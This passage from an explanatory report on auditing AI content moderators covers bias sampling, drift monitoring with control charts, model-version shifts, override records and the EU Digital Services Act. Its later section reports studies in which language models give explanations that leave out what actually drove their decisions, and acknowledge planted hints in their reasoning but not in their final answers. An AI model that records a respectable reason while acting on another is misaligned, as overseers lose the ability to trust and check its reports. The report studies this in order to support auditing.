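The 1,860 posts from each group must all break a rule, because only those can receive an exception. If one post in 50 breaks a rule, the auditor has to search about 93,000 posts per group to find enough. Running 100 posts 20 times each does not remove the need for this search. It measures precisely how the moderator treats those 100 posts, but they may not be typical of the group.

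Comparing many groups requires even more posts. Nine groups make 36 pairs, so an auditor who tests every pair at the 5 percent level should expect about two false alarms even if the moderator is fair. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent by 36, but this roughly doubles the sample needed, to about 3,900 posts per group. It is often better to choose the few most important comparisons in advance and test only those.

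### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well AI systems distinguish this use from abuse. They used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: one against Black people (the n-word), one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority judged the slur reclaimed in about 59 percent of posts. The five-layer audit covered four general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation, with the older Perspective as a comparison.

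Chance and Chang began with what each system's policy covers. Llama Guard 3 forbids content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", which on a faithful reading does not include reclaimed slurs. In practice, it categorized reclaimed and abusive posts in much the same way, as hate. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma names racial slurs explicitly, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a hate-speech category with no definition.

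The systems agreed poorly with the community's labels, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59 percent of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, after receiving extra definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

Five of the systems could explain their answers. Their explanations were very similar even when their decisions differed, so an auditor could not have used them to tell which model was more reliable. The explanations also contained more about how a slur hurts people than about how a community uses it.

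The systems did best on the slur against women and worst on the n-word, for which kappa was below zero for nearly every system and never above 0.04. When the models explained why a use of the n-word was reclaimed, they rarely named Black people unless the prompt brought up group membership, whereas they mentioned LGBT people without that cue when explaining uses of the anti-gay slur.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This moved decisions closer to the community's for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation system, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but further away for Llama 3 and WildChat. Llama Guard and WildGuard could not be steered this way. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, and the models repeated the wording of the definitions whichever answer they gave.

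ShieldGemma's result matters most for exceptions, because the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. Chance and Chang describe the model as less strict overall but no better at telling the two apart. That seems a little harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts. Still, anyone who adds an exception to a prompt should check whether it also makes the model more lenient toward posts it wasn't meant to cover.

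These results have several limitations. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are old models, and 100 posts per slur is a small sample. WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the human annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt seems not to have included this assumption. Without it, "derogatory" is sometimes a reasonable guess. A platform's moderator might be able to use the author's profile and earlier posts, but inferring people's race or sexuality from these would raise privacy problems.

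Leaving up a reclaimed slur is a correct reading of Llama Guard's policy, but it would be an override of a rule that bans the word outright. A moderator with these weaknesses would tend to deny that exception to Black users most often.

### Dialects and languages other than English

The reclaimed-slur posts and the film and television summaries are all in English, so they cannot show how a moderator treats other languages. Meta employees complained that AI moderators miss nuance outside English, but they did not give error rates. Dialect is hard to isolate even within English. Badhe and Tiwari report that their model, working from the policy alone, often mistook African American English for hate speech. But they sorted posts by the group mentioned, and a post about Black people may not be written in that dialect.

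A platform can test for bias more directly by having fluent speakers rewrite real posts in another dialect or language. Other speakers, who have not seen the originals, judge whether the rewrites kept the meaning and tone. The moderator then rules on both versions. The auditor should drop pairs that depend on a pun or a local reference but report how many were dropped, because the moderator may handle those posts worst.

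The auditor should also record the moderator's rule verdict for each version, because a gap between languages may arise before the moderator considers an exception. Suppose 1,000 posts break the drug rule in each language. The moderator recognises 900 of the violations in Sinhala but only 600 in Tamil, and makes exceptions for 5 percent of those it recognises, which gives 45 overrides in Sinhala and 30 in Tamil. The exception rate is the same in both languages. Tamil speakers receive fewer exceptions because the moderator misses 400 violations in Tamil, compared with 100 in Sinhala, and raising the exception rate would not correct that.

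## Changes in overrides over time

The tests described so far measure a moderator's behavior at one moment, so their results go out of date when the moderator changes. For example, Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark would make most results from an audit of Gemini obsolete.

### What counts as drift

*Drift* is a change over time in how a moderator decides the same kind of case when nobody has decided to change the policy. The override rate can also change for other reasons.

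One cause of a change in the override rate is a change in policy. The rate falls when a platform writes a recurring exception into its rules, as the Oversight Board asked Meta to do after the passport case.

The override rate can also change because people post different things. The earlier moderator that ignored language spared 22 percent of medical appeals and 2 percent of other rule-breaking posts. If a shortage raises medical appeals from a tenth to a fifth of rule-breaking posts, that moderator's override rate rises from 4 to 6 percent.

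Staff may also correct the moderator deliberately, for instance when they find that it allows scams posing as hospital appeals. The policy stays the same, but staff chose the change and can say which cases should be decided differently. The correction causes drift if it has the side effect of making the moderator refuse genuine appeals.

### How a moderator's decisions can shift

A model update is the most obvious cause of changes in overrides, and its effects can be systematic. Majumdar and colleagues compared models on posts that Bluesky had labelled. Gemini 3.5 rated many of the posts that Gemma 4 called threats or intolerance as only "rude", and a few as safe. A platform that switched from Gemma 4 to Gemini 3.5 would probably see fewer overrides of its rule on threats, because the new model would find fewer threats to excuse.

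Editing a prompt can have a large effect even if the model stays the same. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied AI "judges", models that score other models' answers. Li told one judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The average helpfulness score it gave fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 45 percent of individual scores stayed the same.

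Staff may also add example cases to the prompt. Five examples of justified medical exceptions could make the moderator more likely to spare medical appeals, as intended, or content of every kind. When researchers told ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed slurs, it also became somewhat more lenient toward abusive posts.

The last cause is feedback. If the platform gives the moderator its own earlier overrides as guidance, each exception can make the next one more likely. If this raised the override rate by a tenth every month, a rate of 4 percent would become 4.4 percent after one month, which would be easy to miss, and 12.6 percent after a year. The rate could also fall if the guidance consisted mostly of refusals to make exceptions. Direct evidence on overrides is lacking, but *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns of a similar loop when developers train new models on the outputs of old ones.

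### A control chart for live decisions

A *control chart* plots a rate over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 rule-breaking posts a week, and the moderator overrode the rules on 4 percent of such posts during a period when staff had checked its work. With *p* for that baseline and *n* for the weekly sample, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits:

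limits = p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

The square root is the standard error, here about 0.62 percentage points, so the limits run from about 2.1 to 5.9 percent. If nothing has changed, the rate will fall outside them by chance in only about three weeks in a thousand.

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. In the medicine shortage example, the rate rose to 6 percent because people posted more appeals, and the chart would raise an alarm in more than half of such weeks. The auditor can prevent these alarms by adjusting the baseline to the mix of posts. With 200 medical appeals and 800 other posts, the expected number of overrides is 60 (0.22 × 200 + 0.02 × 800), so 60 overrides wouldn't raise an alarm. Something other than the moderator has to sort the posts by type, because otherwise a change in the moderator could alter the baseline too.

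Hospitals already adjust for patients' age and sex when they check AI systems for changes over time. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored two commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays. They estimated how likely each system was to report a given abnormality in a patient of a given age and sex, then looked for signs that the odds had doubled or halved. The outputs were stable for most abnormalities, but neither company updated its model during the study, so it was a weak test of the method.

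At one of the two sites in their study, human readers agreed with the AI more and more over ten sessions, possibly because they had started to defer to it. This is another reason for auditors to hide the AI's decision from human reviewers. If reviewers can see it, disagreement may fall only because the reviewers have changed.

### A cumulative-sum chart for slow changes

The control chart tests each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small but lasting change. If the true override rate rises from 4 to 5 percent, the chart takes about nine weeks on average to raise an alarm. If the rate rises only to 4.5 percent, the chart takes about ten months on average.

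A *cumulative-sum chart* adds up the small excesses from week to week. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the method in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

new total = old total + this week's rate − baseline − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

The allowance stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and is usually half of the smallest change worth detecting. To detect a rise from 4 to 5 percent, the auditor would set it at 0.5 points and might raise an alarm when the total passes 2:

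| Week | Override rate | Excess over 4.5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

No single week comes close to the control chart's limit of 5.9 percent, but the total passes 2 in week 5. With these settings, the cumulative-sum chart takes about five weeks on average to detect a lasting rise to 5 percent and about four months to detect one to 4.5 percent. It raises roughly as few false alarms as the control chart. With a lower alarm level, it would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms. The auditor needs a second total to detect falls.

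The same chart can track how often human reviewers disagree with the moderator, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes for AI judges in medicine. There too, rising disagreement may come from a change in the cases rather than in the judge.

### Deciding the same cases again

Both charts track the override rate, which can stay steady even if the moderator starts making exceptions for different posts. A *fixed case set* can help detect such a shift. It is a stored collection of cases that the moderator decides again at intervals and after every known change to the model or prompt. This repeats the single-date replay test over time. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the decisions beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the moderator.

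Suppose two versions of a moderator decide the same 400 posts:

| | New version spares | New version removes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version spares** | 40 | 20 |
| **Old version removes** | 20 | 320 |

Both versions spare 60 posts, or 15 percent, but the new version removes 20 of the posts that the old one spared, and 40 decisions have changed in total. If two runs of the old version differ on only 10 posts, chance can't explain most of the 40 changes. The auditor should store results from several runs of the old version in advance, since the model's supplier may retire it without notice.

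The fixed case set has a blind spot too, because it contains only the kinds of posts that somebody thought to include. If the moderator mishandles appeals in a new kind of crisis, only the live decisions can show it. The two methods work best together:

| | Fixed cases decided as before | Fixed cases decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Live rate steady** | No sign of drift | The moderator has changed, but gains and losses cancel out |
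| **Live rate changed** | People probably post different things, or the moderator has changed on posts unlike those in the set | The moderator has changed |

Li tested how large such a set has to be. Li mixed human-labelled answers into a simulated stream of new ones, then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled answers, and one of them re-scored for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 labelled answers re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a related test with a harsher judge, the method with the smaller set wrongly attributed the change to the new answers instead of the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

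Checking for changes too often can be as bad as checking too little, because every additional test adds to the chance of a false alarm. Li applied an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level after every re-scored answer, and it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's method avoids this by treating the monitoring as a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary sum of money and bets part of it on each new score, at odds that are fair if the judge has not changed. In that case, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5 percent, however often somebody checks.

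### Measured changes between model versions

Commercial AI models change over time. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed between versions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes another study from that year, which found that scores from the toxicity detector Perspective had shifted enough to change the ranking of language models. Recent studies have measured such changes in current systems, but none involves a moderator that can override rules.

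*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) is the study closest to content moderation. In the summer of 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce the same 3,121 Wikipedia texts and recorded which ones the chatbots refused. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for texts on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for texts on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. OpenAI had not announced either change.

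The percentages are less dramatic than they look, since the 20 percent for abortion was only two texts. Each round also included only one attempt per text, so some of the change could be due to chance. Dai and colleagues checked this for GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had risen soon afterwards. They asked it 100 times to repeat a text on anti-abortion movements that it had not refused before, and it refused 75 times. A real change is therefore likely, but its cause is unknown.

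*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found much larger changes when AI models reviewed papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62 percent of 183 randomly chosen papers favourably, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 10 percent favourably. Between the two versions, 95 papers went from a favourable rating to an unfavourable one, and none went the other way. Google's models showed a similar drop on 60 papers, from 68 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Run-to-run variation can't explain these drops, because repeating the reviews with the same version changed at most 5 of about 24 ratings.

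Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers did not close the gap between the two Claude versions, which were still 79 percentage points apart on a smaller sample.

However, the two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. When Guo counted the top 30 percent of each version's ranking as accepted, the versions' decisions matched on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when the decisions were based on their ratings. An update might similarly make a moderator much less likely to grant exceptions while barely changing how it ranks posts by how much they deserve one. If the moderator scores each post's case for an exception, staff could largely correct this by changing the score needed to get one.

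Moving a threshold is not always enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals:

| Version change | Average score | Share of the top 30 percent that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Hardly changed | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% |

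Some of this turnover is ordinary variation between runs, although repeated runs of the same version agreed closely. The average score is a poor check, since Gemma's hardly changed even though more than a third of its top proposals did. Mistral's new version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so an auditor who read only the explanations might well have noticed nothing.

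Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the scores if only the average has moved, scoring the cases again if their order has changed, and not deploying a model that no longer distinguishes between cases. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal did little to close the gaps, so adding background information to a moderator's prompt may not undo the effects of an update.

An update can make a judge harsher or more lenient, and the direction is hard to predict. Claude and Gemini became harsher on the conference papers, while Qwen became more lenient on the proposals. In essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that severity shifted in all five version changes it tested, in no consistent direction. Updates also do not reliably make a judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust improvement between successive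 releases of the MiniMax models.

These changes may be larger or smaller when a model decides whether to set a rule aside, since that is a different task from rating papers and essays. But both tasks depend on where the model sets its threshold in unclear cases, and a platform should expect an update to move that threshold until a test shows otherwise.

### How Pinterest checks its model's labels

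Pinterest uses an LLM to measure how much prohibited content its users see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. It draws a random sample that favours widely viewed and risky posts, has the LLM label them, and weights the results to estimate the share of all views that went to violating posts. The labels do not lead to action against posts or users.

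Before a measurement goes into use, the model and prompt must perform well enough on a *gold set*, a collection of posts that policy experts have labelled. Afterwards, people check a random subsample of the daily posts, and the company periodically tests the model on refreshed gold sets to detect drift. It also uses a fixed model version where possible and records the model, prompt and policy versions with each run. Dobi and colleagues do not report how much drift these checks have found.

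A change of model could be mistaken for a change on the platform. Under one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. If Pinterest replaced Gemini with Claude, violations would appear to fall even though users saw the same posts.

Small errors also matter a great deal when the thing measured is rare. If *r* is the model's recall, *f* its false positive rate and *θ* the true share of views that go to violating posts, then:

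measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose one view in 1,000 goes to a violating post, and the model catches 90 percent of violations but wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000. The measured share would be 0.19 percent, almost twice the true figure. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect. Before accepting that the rise is real, staff use the model to relabel the same posts and send the most influential ones to experts. An auditor could do the same after an alarm about overrides, particularly if an AI system identified them.

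### When a changing practice is learning

Suppose a moderator spares 30 percent of genuine hospital appeals in January and 90 percent in June. The charts would trigger an alert, and results on the fixed case set would confirm that the moderator had changed, but most people would call the change an improvement. A moderator that could never change would keep repeating its early mistakes.

Medicine has a similar problem. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration then required AI algorithms to stay unmodified after approval. This kept out harmful updates, but an unmodified algorithm can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. A moderator that never changes may likewise fall behind new slang and new kinds of scams.

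A platform can reasonably describe a change in overrides as learning if it told at least the auditor in advance, gave a reason, and applies the new practice to all similar cases. For example, if the reason is that removing hospital appeals during a shortage defeats the drug rule's purpose, the moderator should leave up such appeals in Tamil as readily as in Sinhala.

Of these conditions, the stated reason is the most useful for an audit because staff can use it to predict which decisions should change. Before the change, they mark those posts in the fixed case set. Suppose they mark 12 of 400. If the new version changes its decision on 11 of those and 2 others, it has learned roughly what they intended. If it changes 11 of those and 40 others, most of the differences are drift, even though the platform announced the change.

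A change that nobody chose still counts as drift even if it is an improvement, and this seems right. If staff don't know why the moderator became more lenient with hospitals, they can't tell whether it will next be lenient with drug sellers who mention a hospital. Staff can review the new decisions and adopt the practice if they like it, but they then need a reason for it and must apply it evenly.

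These conditions separate changes that somebody chose from drift, which nobody chose. A platform could still meet all of them with a bad change. For example, it could announce that it will no longer spare satire of politicians, give a reason and apply the change to everyone. Experts therefore still have to judge whether the new decisions are better, for instance by counting fixes and regressions.

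A moderator that uses each override as guidance for the next case can hardly meet the conditions, because its practice changes a little with every decision. The platform could instead hold the guidance constant and update it once a month, which would give staff a definite change to explain and test. (Whether a repeated override should become a written rule is a separate question.)

### How fixed case sets age and leak

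A fixed case set becomes less useful as language, events and policies change. A post that used current slang two years ago may no longer resemble what people write. The experts' labels can also go out of date. Li notes that if people's standards change, then until somebody refreshes the set, disagreement with the old labels is weaker evidence that the judge has changed. As in any replay test, the auditor also has to store each case's original date and background.

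Replacing all the cases at once would prevent comparison with earlier results. The auditor can replace perhaps a quarter of them at a time and have the same version of the moderator decide both the outgoing and incoming cases. If it spares 15 percent of the outgoing cases and 20 percent of the incoming ones, the difference comes from the cases, and the auditor can allow for it in later comparisons.

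Cases can also leak into a model's training data, so that the model recalls what happened instead of judging the case afresh. Guo gave models only the titles of 60 papers whose fate the conference had already decided. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of them, and named the right first author all 27 times it gave a name. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers that it said it recognised, when its usual rates predicted about 5. (It also claimed to recognise papers that appeared months after its release, so these claims are poor evidence of memory.)

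The "Napalm Girl" photograph would also be a bad test case, since a model may well have been trained on accounts of Facebook removing it and then reversing the decision. Less famous cases could also end up in the training data if the test set is drawn from reviewers' past decisions, which Meta uses to train its models. Staff can cause a similar problem without retraining the model if they keep adjusting the prompt until the moderator does well on the test set.

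The auditor should therefore keep the cases out of the training data and hide some of them from the staff who write the prompts. Adding posts written after the model's training ended also helps. If the moderator does much better on the old posts than on new ones that experts consider equally hard, it may have seen the old ones before.

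## Recorded reasons and the use of past cases

An auditor who finds that a moderator left one post up and removed a similar one may not know which decision to correct. If the moderator recorded a reason for the first decision, the auditor can check whether that reason also covers the second post. Recorded reasons also let a platform reuse its overrides, either as examples for later decisions or as drafts of new rules.

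### What an override record has to hold

An *override record* is the stored entry for an override. Another person should be able to check the decision from the record alone, because asking an AI moderator about it later would only produce a new explanation. Suppose an AI moderator with the power to make exceptions had decided the Sri Lankan union's case in May 2022. Its record might look like this:

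| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule verdict | Violating, because the post asks for pharmaceutical drugs |
| Rule set aside | The ban on asking for drugs in the restricted goods policy |
| Feature relied on | The post asks for donated medicines during a national shortage that medical authorities have confirmed |
| Final decision | Leave up |
| System version | Versions of the model, prompt and policy, and the news about the shortage that the model received |
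| What would reverse the result | The shortage ends, or the union offers the medicines for sale |

A reader can use the first two fields to check whether there was a rule to override, and an auditor can use the system version to replay the case. The platform also has to keep the post, which for the torn passport would mean storing somebody's personal data, so it should limit who can open these records.

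The last field is easy to get wrong when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States that has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma 4 explained only that the assets were too high. That was true, but a family that brought its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again.

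In general, a change reverses a decision only if it removes every reason that would be sufficient alone. Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations of refusals from 20 models and checked whether changing the facts they cited could have reversed the refusal. When several reasons applied, the strongest commercial models cited enough facts to reverse it in 92 to 99 percent of cases, but the weakest model tested did so in 23 percent. Checking whether the cited reason was correct detected inadequate explanations no better than chance, because a correct reason can still be incomplete. Asking for every rule that applied helped all the open models that had room to improve.

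An override can also have more than one sufficient reason. If the moderator would have allowed the union's post as newsworthy even without the shortage, the end of the shortage would not change the result, and the record should give both reasons.

The platform should fill in the same fields when the moderator considers an exception and refuses it. Otherwise an auditor can read why some posts stayed up but has no refusals to compare them with.

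### Reasons as commitments

A stated reason applies to more than one post. If the moderator leaves up the union's post because it asks for donated medicines during a confirmed shortage, the moderator should also leave up any other post that breaks the drug rule in the same way, unless something else about the other post justifies a different result.

Suppose a clinic in Jaffna posts a request in Tamil for donated insulin the same week, and the moderator removes it. The reason recorded for the union's post also covers the clinic's, so something has gone wrong. The removal may be a mistake, in which case the platform should restore the post.

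Alternatively, the recorded reason may have been incomplete. Perhaps anyone could check who the union was, while the clinic's account was two days old and asked for money through a private bank account. This distinction is sensible because the clinic might be a scam, but it changes the reason in the first record to "an organisation *whose identity people can check* asked for donated medicines during a confirmed shortage". The moderator then has to apply the identity condition in every case.

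The auditor can test the amended reason on older cases. Suppose the moderator has spared 30 appeals for the original reason, and 12 of them came from accounts that nobody could identify. Either those 12 overrides were wrong, or the clinic's identity was not why the moderator removed its post. If all 12 appeals were in Sinhala, the auditor should suspect that language affected the decisions. Without this test, a moderator could explain away any inconsistency, because any two posts differ in some way.

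A reason can also be too vague or too narrow to commit the moderator to anything. "Public interest" could justify sparing almost any post, while "an appeal by this union on this date" covers only one. An auditor can test for vagueness by asking several readers to pick out the posts a reason covers. If they choose very different posts, the reason is too vague to check. If they agree on 50 posts and the moderator spares 44, it has followed its own reason 88 percent of the time, and the auditor can then examine the other six.

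A moderator can apply a bad reason consistently, such as leaving up every threat whose author sounds remorseful, but the record at least lets people see the reason and object to it.

### What reviewers and judges have to write down

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban had announced the reopening of schools for girls. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), a reviewer removed the post as praise of a terrorist organisation, and a second reviewer agreed on appeal. Meta's policy had a written exception for reporting on such organisations, and the company restored the post after the Board selected the case.

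Meta told the Board it could not explain why both reviewers had made the wrong decision. Moderators did not have to document their reasons beyond classifying the violation, here as "praise". The reviewers may have forgotten the exception, thought it did not cover good news about the Taliban, or doubted that the newspaper was merely reporting. Meta would need to remind them of the rule in the first case, rewrite it in the second, and explain how to judge intent in the third. The Board asked Meta to find the cause of such errors, but a record containing only the word "praise" does little to identify it.

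US federal judges must give specific reasons for any sentence outside the guideline range, on a form that goes to the Sentencing Commission. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012), in *Booker Rules*, explain that Congress wanted appeals courts to check whether departures were reasonable and the Commission to revise the guidelines in light of judges' decisions. They argue that this process broke down while the guidelines were binding and improved after *Booker* made them advisory. Baron-Evans worked for the federal public defenders, who supported the advisory system. A platform's policy staff could similarly use override records to revise its written rules.

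Judges have far more time for each case than frontline reviewers do. An AI moderator can quickly write a paragraph about every exception, so a platform that uses one can no longer cite a lack of time for leaving exceptions unexplained.

### Article 17 of the Digital Services Act

European law already requires platforms to give reasons for many decisions. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), a service that hosts users' content must send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, suspends an account or stops payments because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty does not cover deceptive bulk advertising. The statement must include:

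- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether automated systems found the content or helped to make the decision
- the law or term that the content broke, and why it did so
- how the user can challenge the decision

The statement must be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. Larger platforms must also send their statements to a public database that the European Commission runs.

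These statements are of limited use for auditing overrides, because Article 17 applies only to restrictions. If a moderator finds that the union's post breaks the drug rule but leaves it fully visible, the platform does not have to give anyone a statement of reasons. Under Article 16, it must tell anyone who reported the post as illegal what it decided, but that article does not require the same detail. An outside researcher therefore can't use the database to find out when the platform left up a post that broke a rule. Article 17 also does not require statements to give the system version or describe what would have reversed the result.

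Article 17 matters more when an override removes a permitted post. Suppose a platform takes down the post about the threatened doctor's daily routine. If the post is legal, the platform has to cite a term that the post broke, but a permitted post by definition broke no ordinary rule. Without a published emergency power, the platform would have to interpret a broad term loosely enough to cover the post.

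### Whether a stated reason is the real one

An LLM can write a plausible reason for almost any decision. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what influenced the model, and they usually test this by changing the input and seeing what happens to the answer.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials the model chose the woman 74 percent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, the model chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time. Neither set of explanations mentioned sex, so an auditor who read them would have found acceptable reasons both times.

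Models newer than GPT-3.5 also leave influences on their answers out of their stated reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints that pointed to an answer. The hints included the user's opinion and information that the model should not have had. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that it writes before answering. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a 2025 experiment that Young built on, the rates were 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

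An auditor may also find different evidence in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, although a short answer may just leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a platform that stores only the final explanation may lose the most useful evidence. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

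A moderator may seldom meet anything like a planted hint, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar failures on ordinary yes-or-no questions. Models applied different standards depending on which of two places a question named first, and their explanations never gave the order as a reason. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. They gave 18 models cases about health, business and ethics, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features for most of the datasets, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure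 is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of their errors, which is a gain of 25 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations contained some information. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. A platform should therefore have the moderator write its own reasons instead of asking a second model to supply them afterwards.

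Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors wrongly predicted the decision in the next case. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle applied equally to both cases, so the second decision showed that something else had influenced the model.

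None of these experiments involved a moderator that could override rules. But they give a platform good grounds to treat a recorded reason as a prediction, possibly wrong, about other cases.

### Changing the feature that a reason cites

The most direct way to test a recorded reason is to change the feature it cites, such as the shortage in the union's case, and replay the case. The auditor should also change features that the record leaves out. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers add a single detail, such as the word "secretly", and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. A faithful model's explanation mentions the detail if and only if the detail changes the decision.

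Suppose an auditor runs each version of the union's post 100 times:

| Version | Times spared |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| No shortage | 86 |
| Anonymous account instead of the union | 30 |
| No shortage and an anonymous account | 4 |

The moderator's recorded reason is the shortage, but removing the shortage makes almost no difference, while hiding the union's identity makes a large one. The moderator seems to have relied on the union's reputation and recorded a more respectable reason. However, the last row shows that when the appeal is anonymous, removing the shortage reduces the number of times the moderator spares it from 30 to 4. The shortage therefore has some influence, which is hidden when the union is named. An auditor who changed only one feature at a time would have missed this. The auditor also has to remove the shortage from the background information, or the model can still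 rely on it.

The field that records what would reverse the decision is even simpler to test. The auditor makes the change it describes and checks whether the decision reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores models' proposed edits this way and also checks how small they are. Size matters because replacing the whole post with unrelated, harmless text would reverse most decisions without explaining them.

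Rule citations are easier to count than free-text reasons, but they need the same test. In the main tests of LEDGER, the system that adds a playbook of tested rules to a policy, the model cited at least one rule in 88 to 99.6 percent of cases. Badhe and Tiwari point out that these citations are the model's own report and do not prove that it followed the rules. They also say that editing or deleting a rule mainly changed the decisions that had cited it, which is some evidence that the cited rules affected the decisions.

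In the Bluesky study, the citations of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 differed more when the two models chose different labels for a post. The same was true of Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, whose citations had a correlation of 0.87 when their labels matched and 0.48 when they did not. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. That pattern could help an auditor find posts on which the models differ about whether an exception applies.

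It would not show the auditor which model is right. Majumdar and colleagues report that, on these posts, the two human judges agreed 60 percent of the time about which model had better support in the policy, but only 40 percent of the time about which had made the better decision. Careful people can still dispute a decision that is supported by a well-chosen citation.

### Past overrides as precedents

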